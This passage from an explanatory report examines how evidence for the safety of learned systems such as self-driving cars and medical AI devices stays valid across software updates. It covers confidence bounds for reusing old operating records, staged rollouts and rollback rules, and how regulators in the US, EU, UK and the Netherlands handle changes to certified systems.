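The provider can assess the results itself, give them to an independent assessor, or use either assessment to apply for certification. In the most automated version, which ETSI calls a "living certificate", the certification body's software continuously monitors the evidence and can trigger a renewal or revocation. The provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body is liable for the correctness of the decision. Fraunhofer FOKUS's page describes a more cautious process, in which an authority receives the reports and decides whether to issue or revoke the certificate.

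The cautious version has clear advantages for safety-critical systems, because a certificate that software revokes after one bad measurement and restores after the next good one would be hard to rely on. Herd and Heinemann recommend acting only when a drop in confidence persists for a set time or number of observations. This makes sense for gradual decline, but an operator should act on a serious event, such as a vehicle striking a pedestrian, the first time it happens.

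ETSI gives two worked examples, neither of them safety-critical. In one, a customer support assistant must not reveal personal data in more than 0.5% of its outputs and log entries. A scan finds such data in 0.3%, so the system passes. But if the scan caught only half of the leaks and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 0.6% and the system should fail. The specification requires providers to identify sources of measurement error, including errors from any AI in the testing tool, but the example report gives no error rate for the scan.

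In the other example, a sales-forecasting program fails because recent data differ too much from its training data, with a drift measure of 0.27 against a limit of 0.20. The report changes the program's status to "non-conformant (temporary)" and requires retraining within eight days. It does not state whether the program may keep running until then. A shop can probably tolerate a week of poor forecasts, but whether to keep the system running would be the most urgent question for a car that fails to yield.

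The approach also lets the provider choose the measurements and propose the thresholds. A provider that measured failures to yield only in daylight could keep its certificate even if its vehicles often failed to yield at night. The initial review of the measurement plan therefore matters at least as much as the automated checks that follow.

### Evidence that expires

Evidence can also stop supporting a claim without any breach. If engineers replace the network that detects pedestrians, track tests of the old network no longer apply to the car, but they don't show that the new network is dangerous. *R-BED* calls a claim in this state "unresolved", as opposed to "refuted", and doesn't allow full deployment while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.

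*R-BED* proposes an Evidence Validity Register that records, for each piece of evidence, the exact configuration tested, the test conditions, the date, the owner, a review date and the components the evidence depends on. An approval can't remain valid longer than the evidence behind it, and the default maximum is 90 days for the risks that need the closest monitoring.

When a component changes, the effect on a piece of evidence depends on the size of the change and on how strongly the evidence depends on that component:

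| Dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In the crossing example, the track tests depend critically on the detection network. After a minor change to the network, engineers have to repeat the tests, and the old results support the existing approval only until a set deadline. After a major change, the old results no longer count. Brake measurements don't depend on the network, so they stay valid.

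The table only works if people declare the right dependencies and judge the size of a change correctly. Both are hard with neural networks. Suppose engineers retrain the detection network to recognize cones better and call the change minor. If the register lists the network as merely relevant to pedestrian detection, someone only has to review the pedestrian tests, even though retraining can affect everything the network detects. *R-BED* also has no rule for the combined effect of many small patches and recommends that organizations set their own limit.

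Some changes never reach the register because the operator doesn't know about them. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications rely on a language model that another company maintains and may update without notice. The operator would then have to test regularly for changes in behaviour, or insist on a contract that fixes the version.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes monitors that can withdraw support for a claim while the system runs. One kind checks assumptions, such as those about sensor data. Another tracks a confidence score and reopens the claim if the score falls below a limit, such as 0.95. With that limit, the single bad frame in the cone example would reopen the claim. After a change to the system, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They would then decide which evidence to renew first,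 based on how much each claim matters for safety and how much the new evidence would cost.

### How far the proposals have been tested

None of these publications reports a trial on a safety-critical system in service. Herd and Heinemann used a simulator. Herd and colleagues used recorded images and an artificial case with known failure rates, which their method recovered after 5,000 simulated operating cycles. *Towards Continuous Assurance* builds only the part of its framework that applies before deployment and illustrates it with a scenario about a robot that inspects a nuclear store.

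*R-BED* applies its rules to an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds. All 25 attempts to force a refund above the limit fail, but the rules leave the claim unresolved because the true success rate of such attempts could be as high as 13.7%, above the 10% threshold. After 60 failed attempts under a new control, the upper bound falls to 6% and the claim passes for a limited pilot. The example shows that the rules produce definite answers, but does not show whether those answers are correct. Lee and colleagues apply their templates to a real system, but it evaluates government tenders.

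Developers could test such methods on old logs without risk to the public. They would take a period when an update is known to have introduced a fault, run the indicators as if the data were arriving live, and note when the claim would have failed. They would do the same for periods without a known fault to count false alarms.

The crossing example shows why they need both results. Suppose the fleet has 25,000 encounters a week and normally fails to yield in 0.5 per 10,000, until a faulty update raises the rate to 2 per 10,000. An alarm set to go off at five failures in a week would take about 1.8 weeks on average to detect the fault, by which time the cars would have failed to yield about nine times. It would give a false alarm about once every two years. Lowering the threshold to three failures would cut the average delay to just over one week and the number of failures to about six, but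 would cause a false alarm about every eight weeks.

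## Whether the old version's record counts for the new one

Even if an alarm detects a faulty update within two weeks, the cars will have failed several times by then. The operator would rather know before the release, but at that point only the version being replaced has a long record.

### Full credit or none

Retraining can change how a neural network handles any input, and engineers can't tell from the code where its behaviour has changed. Strictly speaking, the miles driven by version 5.2 are a sample of only that version's behaviour.

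IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) argue in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that this neglects useful evidence. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less so. Discarding it can also leave too little data to judge a new version's death rate. At Waymo's pace of just over 4 million miles a week, a version that lasts a month collects fewer than 20 million miles. Under the rule of three, it would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the human rate.

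Counting the old miles in full, by contrast, is too lenient. If version 5.2 had driven 275 million miles without a death, version 5.3 would meet the requirement on its first day, even if retraining had made it less safe.

### Putting a number on "no worse"

Between these extremes, an assessor can state their confidence, φ (phi), that the new version is no worse than the old one. If φ is 0.99, the assessor sees a 1% chance that the new version fails more often.

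Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, build φ into conservative Bayesian inference. In their example, the new version has to match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. The assessor is 90% confident that the old version is at least 100 times safer than that. No car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines fail too. After n_A miles by the old version and n_B by the new one, all without a death, the lowest justifiable confidence in the new version is:

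confidence = G / (G + H + K)

G = (φ − 0.1) × (1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B)

H = 0.1 × (1 − p)^(n_A + n_B)

K = (1 − φ) × (1 − m)^n_A × (1 − p)^n_B

Here p is the human death rate, ε is a hundredth of it, and m is the minimum of one in 10¹⁵. In case G, both versions are 100 times safer than people. In case H, both narrowly miss the target. In case K, the old version is almost perfect and the new one narrowly misses the target.

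The table shows how many miles the new version then needs to drive without a death. Zhao and colleagues give the three figures in the second row, the last as around 170 million. The other figures in the table follow from the formula.

| Clean miles by the old version | φ = 1 | φ = 0.99 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 million | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 0 | 19 million | 177 million |
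| 350 million | 0 | 0 | 161 million |
| 10 billion | 0 | 0 | 258 million |

If the assessor is certain that the update did not make the car more dangerous, old miles count as much as new ones. A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles to the driving required, and with a doubt of 20%, the old record hardly helps. The same figures apply when a car moves to another city, where φ is the assessor's confidence that the new city is no more dangerous.

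The last column contains an apparent paradox. The old version needed only 69 million miles to support the claim. The new one needs 177 million, although it is probably better and has the old version's record behind it. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version was 100 times safer than people, but has no such belief about the new one, only an 80% belief in a comparison. (They describe the claim at this point as being 100 times safer than humans, but the calculation is for parity.)

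More miles driven by the old version don't solve the problem. In the formula, they shrink H, because a mediocre old version would eventually have caused a death, but they barely affect K, because an almost perfect one would have had a clean record anyway. When φ is 0.8, no record of the old version can raise confidence above 78% before the new version has driven at all. The old record is enough on its own only if φ is about 0.96 or higher.

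A very long clean record even raises the requirement. A car with one death every 9 billion miles would probably have had one by 10 billion, so a clean record of that length suggests that the old version is almost perfect. In the worst case, the new version then narrowly misses the safety target. Salako and colleagues acknowledge that nobody believes this, and they take an absurd worst case as a sign that the assessor may have left out relevant knowledge. If the assessor can also justify 90% confidence that the new version is 100 times safer than people, their formula reduces the requirement from 177 million miles to about 81 million.

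Doubts also add up over a series of updates. If each update has a 1% chance of making the car worse, then after 20 updates an assessor can count on only 80% confidence that the current version is no worse than the first. The first version's miles then belong in the last column of the table. A total like Waymo's 271.3 million miles, driven by a succession of versions, loses value in this way as evidence about the latest one.

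### A better system can make tests less informative

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that an assessor who reuses their beliefs about the old system's failure rate as their starting beliefs about the new one becomes too optimistic once the new system has passed some tests. This happens even if the new system is certain to be no worse than the old one, which makes the approach look cautious.

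Suppose the old dosing program is equally likely to fail once in 100,000 decisions or once in 100, and the new one makes 1,000 decisions without a failure. A program that fails once in 100 would almost never pass that test, so an assessor who applies the old beliefs to the new program concludes that it fails about once in 96,000 decisions. But assuming only that the new program is no worse than the old one also allows for a new program that fails once in 1,000 where the old one would have failed once in 100. That improvement makes a bad program harder to detect, because it now has a 37% chance of passing the test. If the assessor allows for this possibility, the expected failure rate is about one in 3,600, or 27 times as high.

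Littlewood and colleagues also find that clean demands on the new system can lower its estimated failure rate only so far. If an assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, the worst-case expected failure rate after 1,000 clean demands on the new system is 1.04 in 1,000. After 10,000 it is 1 in 1,000, and further clean demands don't lower it, because the new system may be only as good as the old one. If the assessor could also justify a 50% chance that the old system has no faults at all, 10,000 clean demands would bring the estimate down to 1 in 27,000. Such confidence is conceivable for a simple reactor shutdown system, but hardly for a neural network.

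### When the season changes and the software doesn't

In the newest work on this problem, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. They motivate a φ of 0.9 by noting that adverse scenarios make up 14% of the driving in the cold half of the year and 9% in the warm half. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The claim to support is a failure rate of at most one in 1,000.

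With 200 clean summer scenarios and none from winter, the paper reports a confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. The paper estimates that 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so the old evidence counts, but much less than the new. The benefit also levels off, as in the example with deaths.

The confidence figures appear to be too high. The method promises the lowest confidence that any beliefs meeting the stated conditions would give, but the following beliefs meet them all and give less:

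| Probability | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

With these beliefs, confidence rises only from 0.827 to 0.847. The paper omits its proof, so the source of the difference is unclear. The rate of exchange is less affected, with 1,000 winter scenarios replacing about 160 summer ones.

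The choice of φ is the weaker part. A drop in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9% is good reason to think summer is safer, but those two percentages don't justify setting φ to 0.9 rather than 0.8 or 0.97. The software also stays the same throughout, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Weather records can show how often it rains in July, but there is no equivalent record of what retraining did to a network.

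### What can justify the confidence

Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has put a number on such a confidence in practice. They suggest that bug fixes succeed more often than they make things worse, so 0.5 would be a conservative value. In the example with deaths, if φ is 0.5 and the old version drove 69 million miles, the new version would need about 300 million miles, which is more than the rule of three requires with no prior beliefs.

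A developer's update history could support a higher φ. If 30 earlier updates turned out no worse, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10% on the share of bad updates, so φ could be 0.9. A φ of 0.96 would take 75 updates without a bad one. But no developer can tell whether a past update slightly raised the death rate, so the history is evidence only about more common events, such as late braking, and only if the next update resembles the earlier ones.

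The strongest grounds that Salako and colleagues describe come from the design. If engineers add an independent monitor that can only trigger a safe action, the new system fails only in situations where the old one would have failed too, whatever the old failure rate was. Some doubt remains, because an added component can bring faults of its own. No such argument is available for a retrained network, so its developers have to rely on tests.

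The value of regression testing, in which developers rerun old cases on the new version, depends heavily on which cases they choose. Suppose version 5.2 failed in 100 of a million logged scenes, and the developers test version 5.3 on those 100. If it passes 60 of them but fails in 60 scenes that version 5.2 handled well, it still fails in 100 of the million. Testing only on old failures can't reveal the new ones, so the test also has to include scenes where the old version did well. If developers also train the new version on the test cases, it may pass them without having learned anything general.

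Comparing both versions on the same inputs avoids that bias. Suppose that, in a large set of scenes, version 5.2 alone fails in 20 and version 5.3 alone fails in 5. Scenes where both fail or both succeed don't show which is better. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to version 5.3 would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than two separate failure rates from different weeks of driving. But the comparison treats all failures as equal, so if the 20 were needless braking and the 5 were missed pedestrians, the update made the car more dangerous. The scorer may also miss mistakes particular to the new version, and the inputs are recordings of the old version's driving.

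In shadow mode, the new version runs in the car on live inputs while the old one keeps control. Those inputs include current roadworks that older recordings lack, and the new version has to keep up in real time on the car's own computer, so shadow mode can expose delays and software crashes that a replay in a data centre wouldn't. But like replay, it can't show what would happen if the new version drove, because the old version still decides where the car goes. Shadow miles therefore don't belong in n_B, the miles driven by the new version.

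Developers can also limit what an update changes, for example by retraining only the planner and leaving the monitor alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that, to a first approximation, a conventional safety subsystem might keep the overall failure rate steady while the learned part evolves. They add that as the learned part evolves, the failures the subsystem has to catch change too. Suppose the old planner makes 100 dangerous proposals a month and the monitor misses 1% of them. The new planner makes only 50, but they are of an unfamiliar kind and the monitor misses 5%. The number of missed proposals rises from 1 to 2.5 a month, although the planner improved and the monitor didn't change.

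### Updates that made a system worse

Zhu and colleagues tested research planners that lost some abilities when trained for a higher score. One kept to its lane less well, and another left the road more often in one of the simulations. These results don't show how often updates worsen the driving of cars in service.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that predict the consequences of their actions. It lists continual updates among the causes of failure that don't require an attacker.

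A system can also fail in a new setting even if its design has not changed. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused the inertial platform of Ariane 4. The engineers wrongly assumed that Ariane 5 would be no harder on the platform than Ariane 4 had been.

### Releasing in stages

Since none of these tests lets the new version act in the world, some doubt has to remain when it first takes control. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much this doubt matters. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion demands, and believes that it fails at most once in 1,000 if that claim is wrong. The upper bound on the chance of an accident at the next demand is then:

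0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

That bound is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Lowering the claimed rate to one failure in 10 billion would barely change the bound. Accident-free operation lowers the bound, but slowly. With 80% confidence in a rate of one in 100,000, it takes 1,000 accident-free demands to bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes a practical way to start small, called "confidence bootstrapping". Limited confidence justifies limited operation, which justifies more confidence if it goes well, and so on. At each stage, the operator works out how much further the fleet can drive before the chance of a mishap exceeds an accepted limit. This distance is called the confidence horizon, and estimating it doesn't require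 the operator to prove an extremely low accident rate.

For example, an operator might be 90% confident that an update is so safe that it will cause no serious mishap during the whole release, and claim nothing about the other 10%. The same kind of worst-case reasoning gives these limits after 10,000 trips without a mishap:

| Size of the next stage | Highest chance of a mishap in it |
|---|---|
| 1,000 trips | 0.4% |
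| 5,000 trips | 1.6% |
| 10,000 trips | 2.6% |
| 90,000 trips | 7.1% |

An operator who accepts 2.6% can plan another 10,000 trips. That takes ten days at 1,000 trips a day, or five if the fleet doubles. If those trips also go well, the record has doubled and the next stage can be twice as long. The chance of a mishap across all stages stays within the original 10%.

The first stage is the exception because no trips precede it. Its limit is 10% however short it is, which is a good reason to begin with a safety driver on board. The calculation also assumes that trips are independent and conditions stay the same, so a summer without failures doesn't justify extending the horizon into winter.

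Frequent updates undermine the scheme because each new version starts with a short record, unless the operator can justify a high φ. At 4 million miles a week, it takes about four months to drive the 69 million miles in the example with deaths, and about ten months to drive the 177 million. A developer that releases monthly will replace each version long before it reaches either total.

### When to roll back

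A staged release limits harm only if the operator stops it in time. The operator should therefore write down the conditions for going back to the old version before the first car gets the update, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away bad results. One serious crash that the new software may have contributed to should be enough to pause the release. For more common failures, the operator needs to set how many will trigger a pause.

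A small rollout stage often has too few encounters to show whether an update is worse. Suppose the old version fails to yield to pedestrians in 2 of every 10,000 encounters and the update doubles that rate. In 20,000 encounters, the old version would average 4 failures and the new one 8. If the operator rolls back at 8 failures, a harmless update would be rolled back about 5% of the time, but the harmful one would be missed 45% of the time. With 100,000 encounters and a limit of 28 failures, false alarms are about as rare and the harmful update is missed only about 2% of the time, but by then it has caused about 20 extra failures. A leading indicator, such as the share of late detections, can reveal the problem sooner.

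The comparison should also be fair. If the update goes first to cars in a sunny city, it will look good because of the weather. Giving the update to randomly chosen cars in the same area exposes both versions to the same weather and traffic.

Rolling back is also a software change, so the old version's record supports the decision only if the maps, sensors and other programs that version depends on have not changed. The old version of a dosing program may have to take over patients whose doses the new version has already altered, a situation absent from the old version's log. If the update fixed a known fault, rolling back restores it, and the operator has to weigh the measured risk of that fault against a suspected risk in the new version.

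## What regulators require when a certified system changes

A developer may need permission to release an update, even with good test results and a careful rollout plan. Regulators decide which changes need fresh approval, what manufacturers must report about systems in use, and whether scores can replace any part of a new review. The rules differ a lot between medicine, road traffic and aviation.

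### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a device once and expects it to stay largely the same. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, manufacturers generally have to file again to change a device already on the market. A developer that retrains its model every few months would have to file every few months, so in 2019 FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer describes its future changes in the original application and, if FDA authorizes the plan, can later make them without another application.

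FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the modifications, how they will be developed, validated and implemented, and their likely impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and when a change still needs a new application.

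A plan isn't "blanket permission" for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. For example, a manufacturer might get advance permission to retrain a program on images from another make of scanner, but not to have it diagnose a different disease. FDA also expects the plan to state whether people or software will implement each change, so a plan could in principle cover automatic updates. In practice, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after approval, devices on the market are generally locked, and manufacturers change them only through controlled validation.

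*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same overall targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The developers kept the patients in the locked test set separate from those used for training and tuning. They also compared the new version with the previous one in patient subgroups to confirm that it was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than an accepted margin.

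Here a test score replaces a new review, but only because the FDA had already reviewed the type of change, the test and the pass marks.

Combining a fixed overall target with subgroup comparisons against the previous version can let a subgroup's performance decline over several updates. Suppose the accepted margin is 5 percentage points, and one subgroup makes up 10% of patients with the disease. Four updates could each lower the program's sensitivity in that subgroup by 4 points and still pass, given a large enough test. Sensitivity there would fall by 16 points in total, but overall sensitivity would fall by only 1.6 points, which a small improvement for everyone else would offset. A fixed minimum for each subgroup would prevent this.

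Fibresolve is also a convenient case because developers can run every version on the same scans and compare the answers with the confirmed diagnoses. Rerunning past cases can't test new doses this way, so a plan for a dosing program would need to limit changes to doses that doctors already choose between, or include a prospective trial in the protocol.

Few manufacturers use PCCPs. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had an authorized plan. Of those plans, 90% reported a list of modifications, 83% a protocol and 72% an impact assessment. The researchers used FDA databases, so some of the missing parts may exist in files that FDA doesn't publish. Even so, an outsider often can't find out which tests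 a future version has to pass.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and say that the barriers remain unidentified. One plausible barrier is that manufacturers have to foresee their changes when they apply. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of European plans to adopt the same mechanism, notes that developers of innovative AI often can't foresee theirs.

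### What FDA asks for after approval

FDA has gone less far on monitoring devices in use. Healthcare Dive reports that a January 2025 draft guidance recommended a plan for monitoring AI devices on the market. FDA's September 2025 *Request For Public Comment* asked for ways to measure how such devices perform in the real world, but stated that it was neither draft nor final guidance and proposed no policy change.

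FDA acknowledged in the request that retrospective tests and static benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments", as quoted in FDA Law Blog's *Request for Comments*. FDA says many AI devices are currently evaluated with these tests, and a PCCP can rely on them too. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists new frameworks for real-world performance evaluation among FDA's priorities for 2026 and describes them as yet to come.

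Manufacturers must report certain adverse events, but *AEGIS* points out that gradual degradation isn't a reportable event. Suppose a program's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, it now misses 150 instead of 100. Each extra miss looks like the misses that FDA accepted when it authorized the program, so only a running total would reveal the decline. Automatic scoring could detect this kind of problem, provided someone later confirms the diagnoses, including those of patients the program cleared.

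### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, and a new one after any "substantial modification". The Act defines this as an unplanned change that affects compliance with its requirements, or a change to the system's intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that, under Article 43(4), a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the initial assessment and documented it in the technical file. This exception covers systems that keep learning in service, so the Act doesn't ban such learning outright.

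The Act does not specify how precisely the provider must describe the change. "We will retrain the model to improve detection" would give an assessor nothing to check. A better entry would name the data sources, limit the change to the detection component, and allow release only if sensitivity stays above 90% in every patient group. *Governing medical AI* calls FDA's PCCP the most developed model for filling this gap.

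High-risk systems must also record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't require a record of every decision with all its inputs, so a log that complies may lack the detail needed to adjudicate a decision. Six months is also short for judging updates, since a developer that releases monthly would need two and a half years of records to show that 30 updates in a row did no harm.

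The Act's post-market monitoring rules require providers to plan how they will collect and analyse performance data, and to use the results to check that the system still complies. Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, although most incidents with medical devices are reported under medical device law instead. A substantially modified system still needs a new assessment, even if its monitoring results are good.

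An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act leaves cars, aircraft, trains and marine equipment largely to their own laws. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws, but the Act's requirements don't bind carmakers directly.

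Medical devices come under both the Act and the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules on significant changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. The reform would add change control plans to the device law as well. That would remove some duplication, but an unforeseen change would still need a new assessment, even if it fixed a dangerous fault.

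### Road vehicles in Europe

European carmakers need type approval, in which an authority checks a type of vehicle, system or part in advance and the approval covers every identical copy. After a software update, the copies may no longer match what the authority checked.

UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to run an audited process for managing updates. For each update, they have to work out whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, they need an extension of the approval or a new one. Otherwise, they can go ahead. An identification number links the approved functions to the software that performs them, much like the version number in a decision log.

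What regulators require depends on how the manufacturer classifies the update. A new colour scheme for the map clearly doesn't affect braking. But if one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands, retraining it could affect every approved function.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 has applied to self-driving vehicles since 2022, and UN members agreed on a wider regulation in 2026. Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos* says the UN standard requires vehicles to be at least as safe as a human driver, and describes the demands on driving skill as limited. Under both regulations, authorities examine the manufacturer's safety management and safety arguments as well as test results. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles in service and report to the authority. The deadline is shorter for serious occurrences than for routine results.

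Regulation 2022/1426 gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative target for putting fully automated vehicles on the market. By the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95% confidence from operation alone would take 30 million hours without a death. A thousand cars driving nonstop would need almost three and a half years to accumulate those hours, so authorities can't wait for that evidence before approving the first car.

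Service data and how often the authority sees them therefore matter more. In the earlier example of a faulty update, the cars failed to yield to pedestrians about five times a week. If the manufacturer didn't notice, the authority might learn of the fault only after 260 failures with yearly reports, or after about 22 with monthly ones.

The system for collecting such data is unfinished. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes in-use safety assessment as "conceptual, not yet operational". It reports that the EU-funded CERTAIN project is designing a monitoring system for vehicles in service because periodic technical inspections can't assess automated driving properly.

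### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for a Statement of Safety Principles, which defines what "safe" means both for approving a self-driving vehicle and for judging the fleet in use. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* describes the draft, which sets the standard as "equivalent to a careful and competent human driver" and contains ten principles based on observable driving behaviour instead of numerical targets. techUK, a trade association, supports this choice and wants the principles applied flexibly. Parliament still has to approve the final version, and a consultation on the wider rules should follow around the turn of the year.

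Without numerical targets, no score can prove compliance by itself. This avoids some of the problems with PDMS, where a planner could run a red light without lowering its score, but it leaves a lot to judgement. An inspector and a manufacturer could watch the same recording and disagree about whether a careful driver would have waited, with no threshold to settle the question.

In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) before an update. NHTSA intervenes afterwards if it finds a defect. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars, with tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether their vehicles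 comply. He aims to finish the rules during President Trump's current term.

Such tests would suit automatic scoring well, and a manufacturer could rerun them after every update. As with PDMS, developers could also train on them, and their software might then pass ten published school-bus scenarios without improving much on a new one. The agency could reduce this risk by varying the scenarios or keeping some secret, although secrecy would conflict with Morrison's promise of certainty.

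Problems found in service still go through recalls. Stillman gives the example of Waymo, whose cars had driven fast through roadworks. The company recalled thousands of them and stopped using freeways.

### The dispute over Tesla's data

In a European dispute about Tesla, an authority accepted operating data that outsiders can't see. The system is Tesla Assisted Driving, which Tesla called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) until November 2026. It steers, brakes and handles junctions, but the driver has to supervise it and remains responsible. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted it provisional approval on 10 April 2026, and eleven other EU countries have since recognized the approval, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026).

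The system didn't fit the existing rules for driver assistance, UN Regulation No. 171. In RDW's presentation *ADAS L2 developments*, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) explain that in an end-to-end system, one large model turns sensor data into control signals. Engineers can't always hold such a model to specific limits, and conventional tests of it are hard to repeat. RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology. The manufacturer has to explain why the technology doesn't fit the rules and present test results proving that it is at least as safe as the rules require.

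RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes the evidence behind the approval. RDW compared data from test vehicles that had the system with data from recent Teslas that did not, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. It checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. RDW also carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads. After approval, it increased reporting from yearly to monthly. By June 2026, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

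The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, urged governments in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) not to recognize the approval until someone other than the manufacturer had answered its questions in public. It wanted evidence that the system improves safety beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires, and that drivers stay attentive over months of ordinary use. According to SicurAUTO.it, ETSC also objects that RDW has published neither its test criteria nor its results, and that the committee of member states deliberates in private. RDW replies that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval, which limits what it can disclose.

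RDW tested the system itself and checked the data, so it would be unfair for ETSC to complain that RDW simply believed Tesla. But outsiders can't check RDW's work either. For example, if trained testers drove the cars with the system and ordinary owners drove the others, part of any difference in safety would come from the drivers. RDW may have corrected for this, and publishing the method would show whether it did.

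The distances are also modest. At the human crash rates that Waymo uses for its US cities, drivers would be in about four injury crashes in 1.8 million kilometres and about 56 in 24 million, including three with serious injuries or deaths. Dutch roads are different and probably safer, but even a tenth of that rate would mean five or six injury crashes over the longer distance. "Relevant" therefore probably excludes some crashes, such as those that other drivers caused, and RDW doesn't define the word. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* asks what the non-relevant incidents were.

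The figure also measures drivers and software together. If a driver brakes before the car runs a red light, the total doesn't include the system's mistake. Counting such interventions would reveal more about the software. It would also help address ETSC's concern about attention, since drivers have little reason to keep watching a system that rarely errs. ETSC cites the US National Transportation Safety Board, which linked overreliance on driver assistance to two fatal crashes. By contrast, Just Auto reports that an Estonian official had concerns about speeding but said Estonia approved the system because drivers remain responsible. Holding drivers responsible for a crash doesn't establish how likely one is.

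RDW's wording has become more cautious. In April, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in its June explanation it said only that the system is "at least as safe". The law requires only equivalent safety, so the approval doesn't depend on the stronger claim.

ETSC and RDW also disagree about whether the American version's record matters in Europe. US authorities are investigating that version for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers when camera visibility is poor. ETSC considers this relevant, but RDW says the versions are not comparable. A different version does need its own evidence, but the two could share a weakness. RDW could show whether they do by publishing how the European version did in tests with red lights and obscured cameras.

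The European version has also changed. SicurAUTO.it lists two updates that RDW approved in November 2026. One reduced the margin by which drivers could let the car exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, so in a 30 km/h zone the car can now do 33 km/h instead of 45. The other added earlier attention warnings and required hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. ETSC argues that UN Regulation No. 171 forbids any preset margin above the speed limit.

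These updates probably made the system safer, since they only add restrictions, but they show how quickly an operating record goes out of date. The 24 million kilometres all came from the earlier version, as did a Belgian road-safety group's test in Brussels in July, in which the car exceeded the speed limit on 16 of 29 stretches. According to TechCentral.ie, a European authority tests every update before release, but Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe a narrower assessment of how software updates affect the exemptions.

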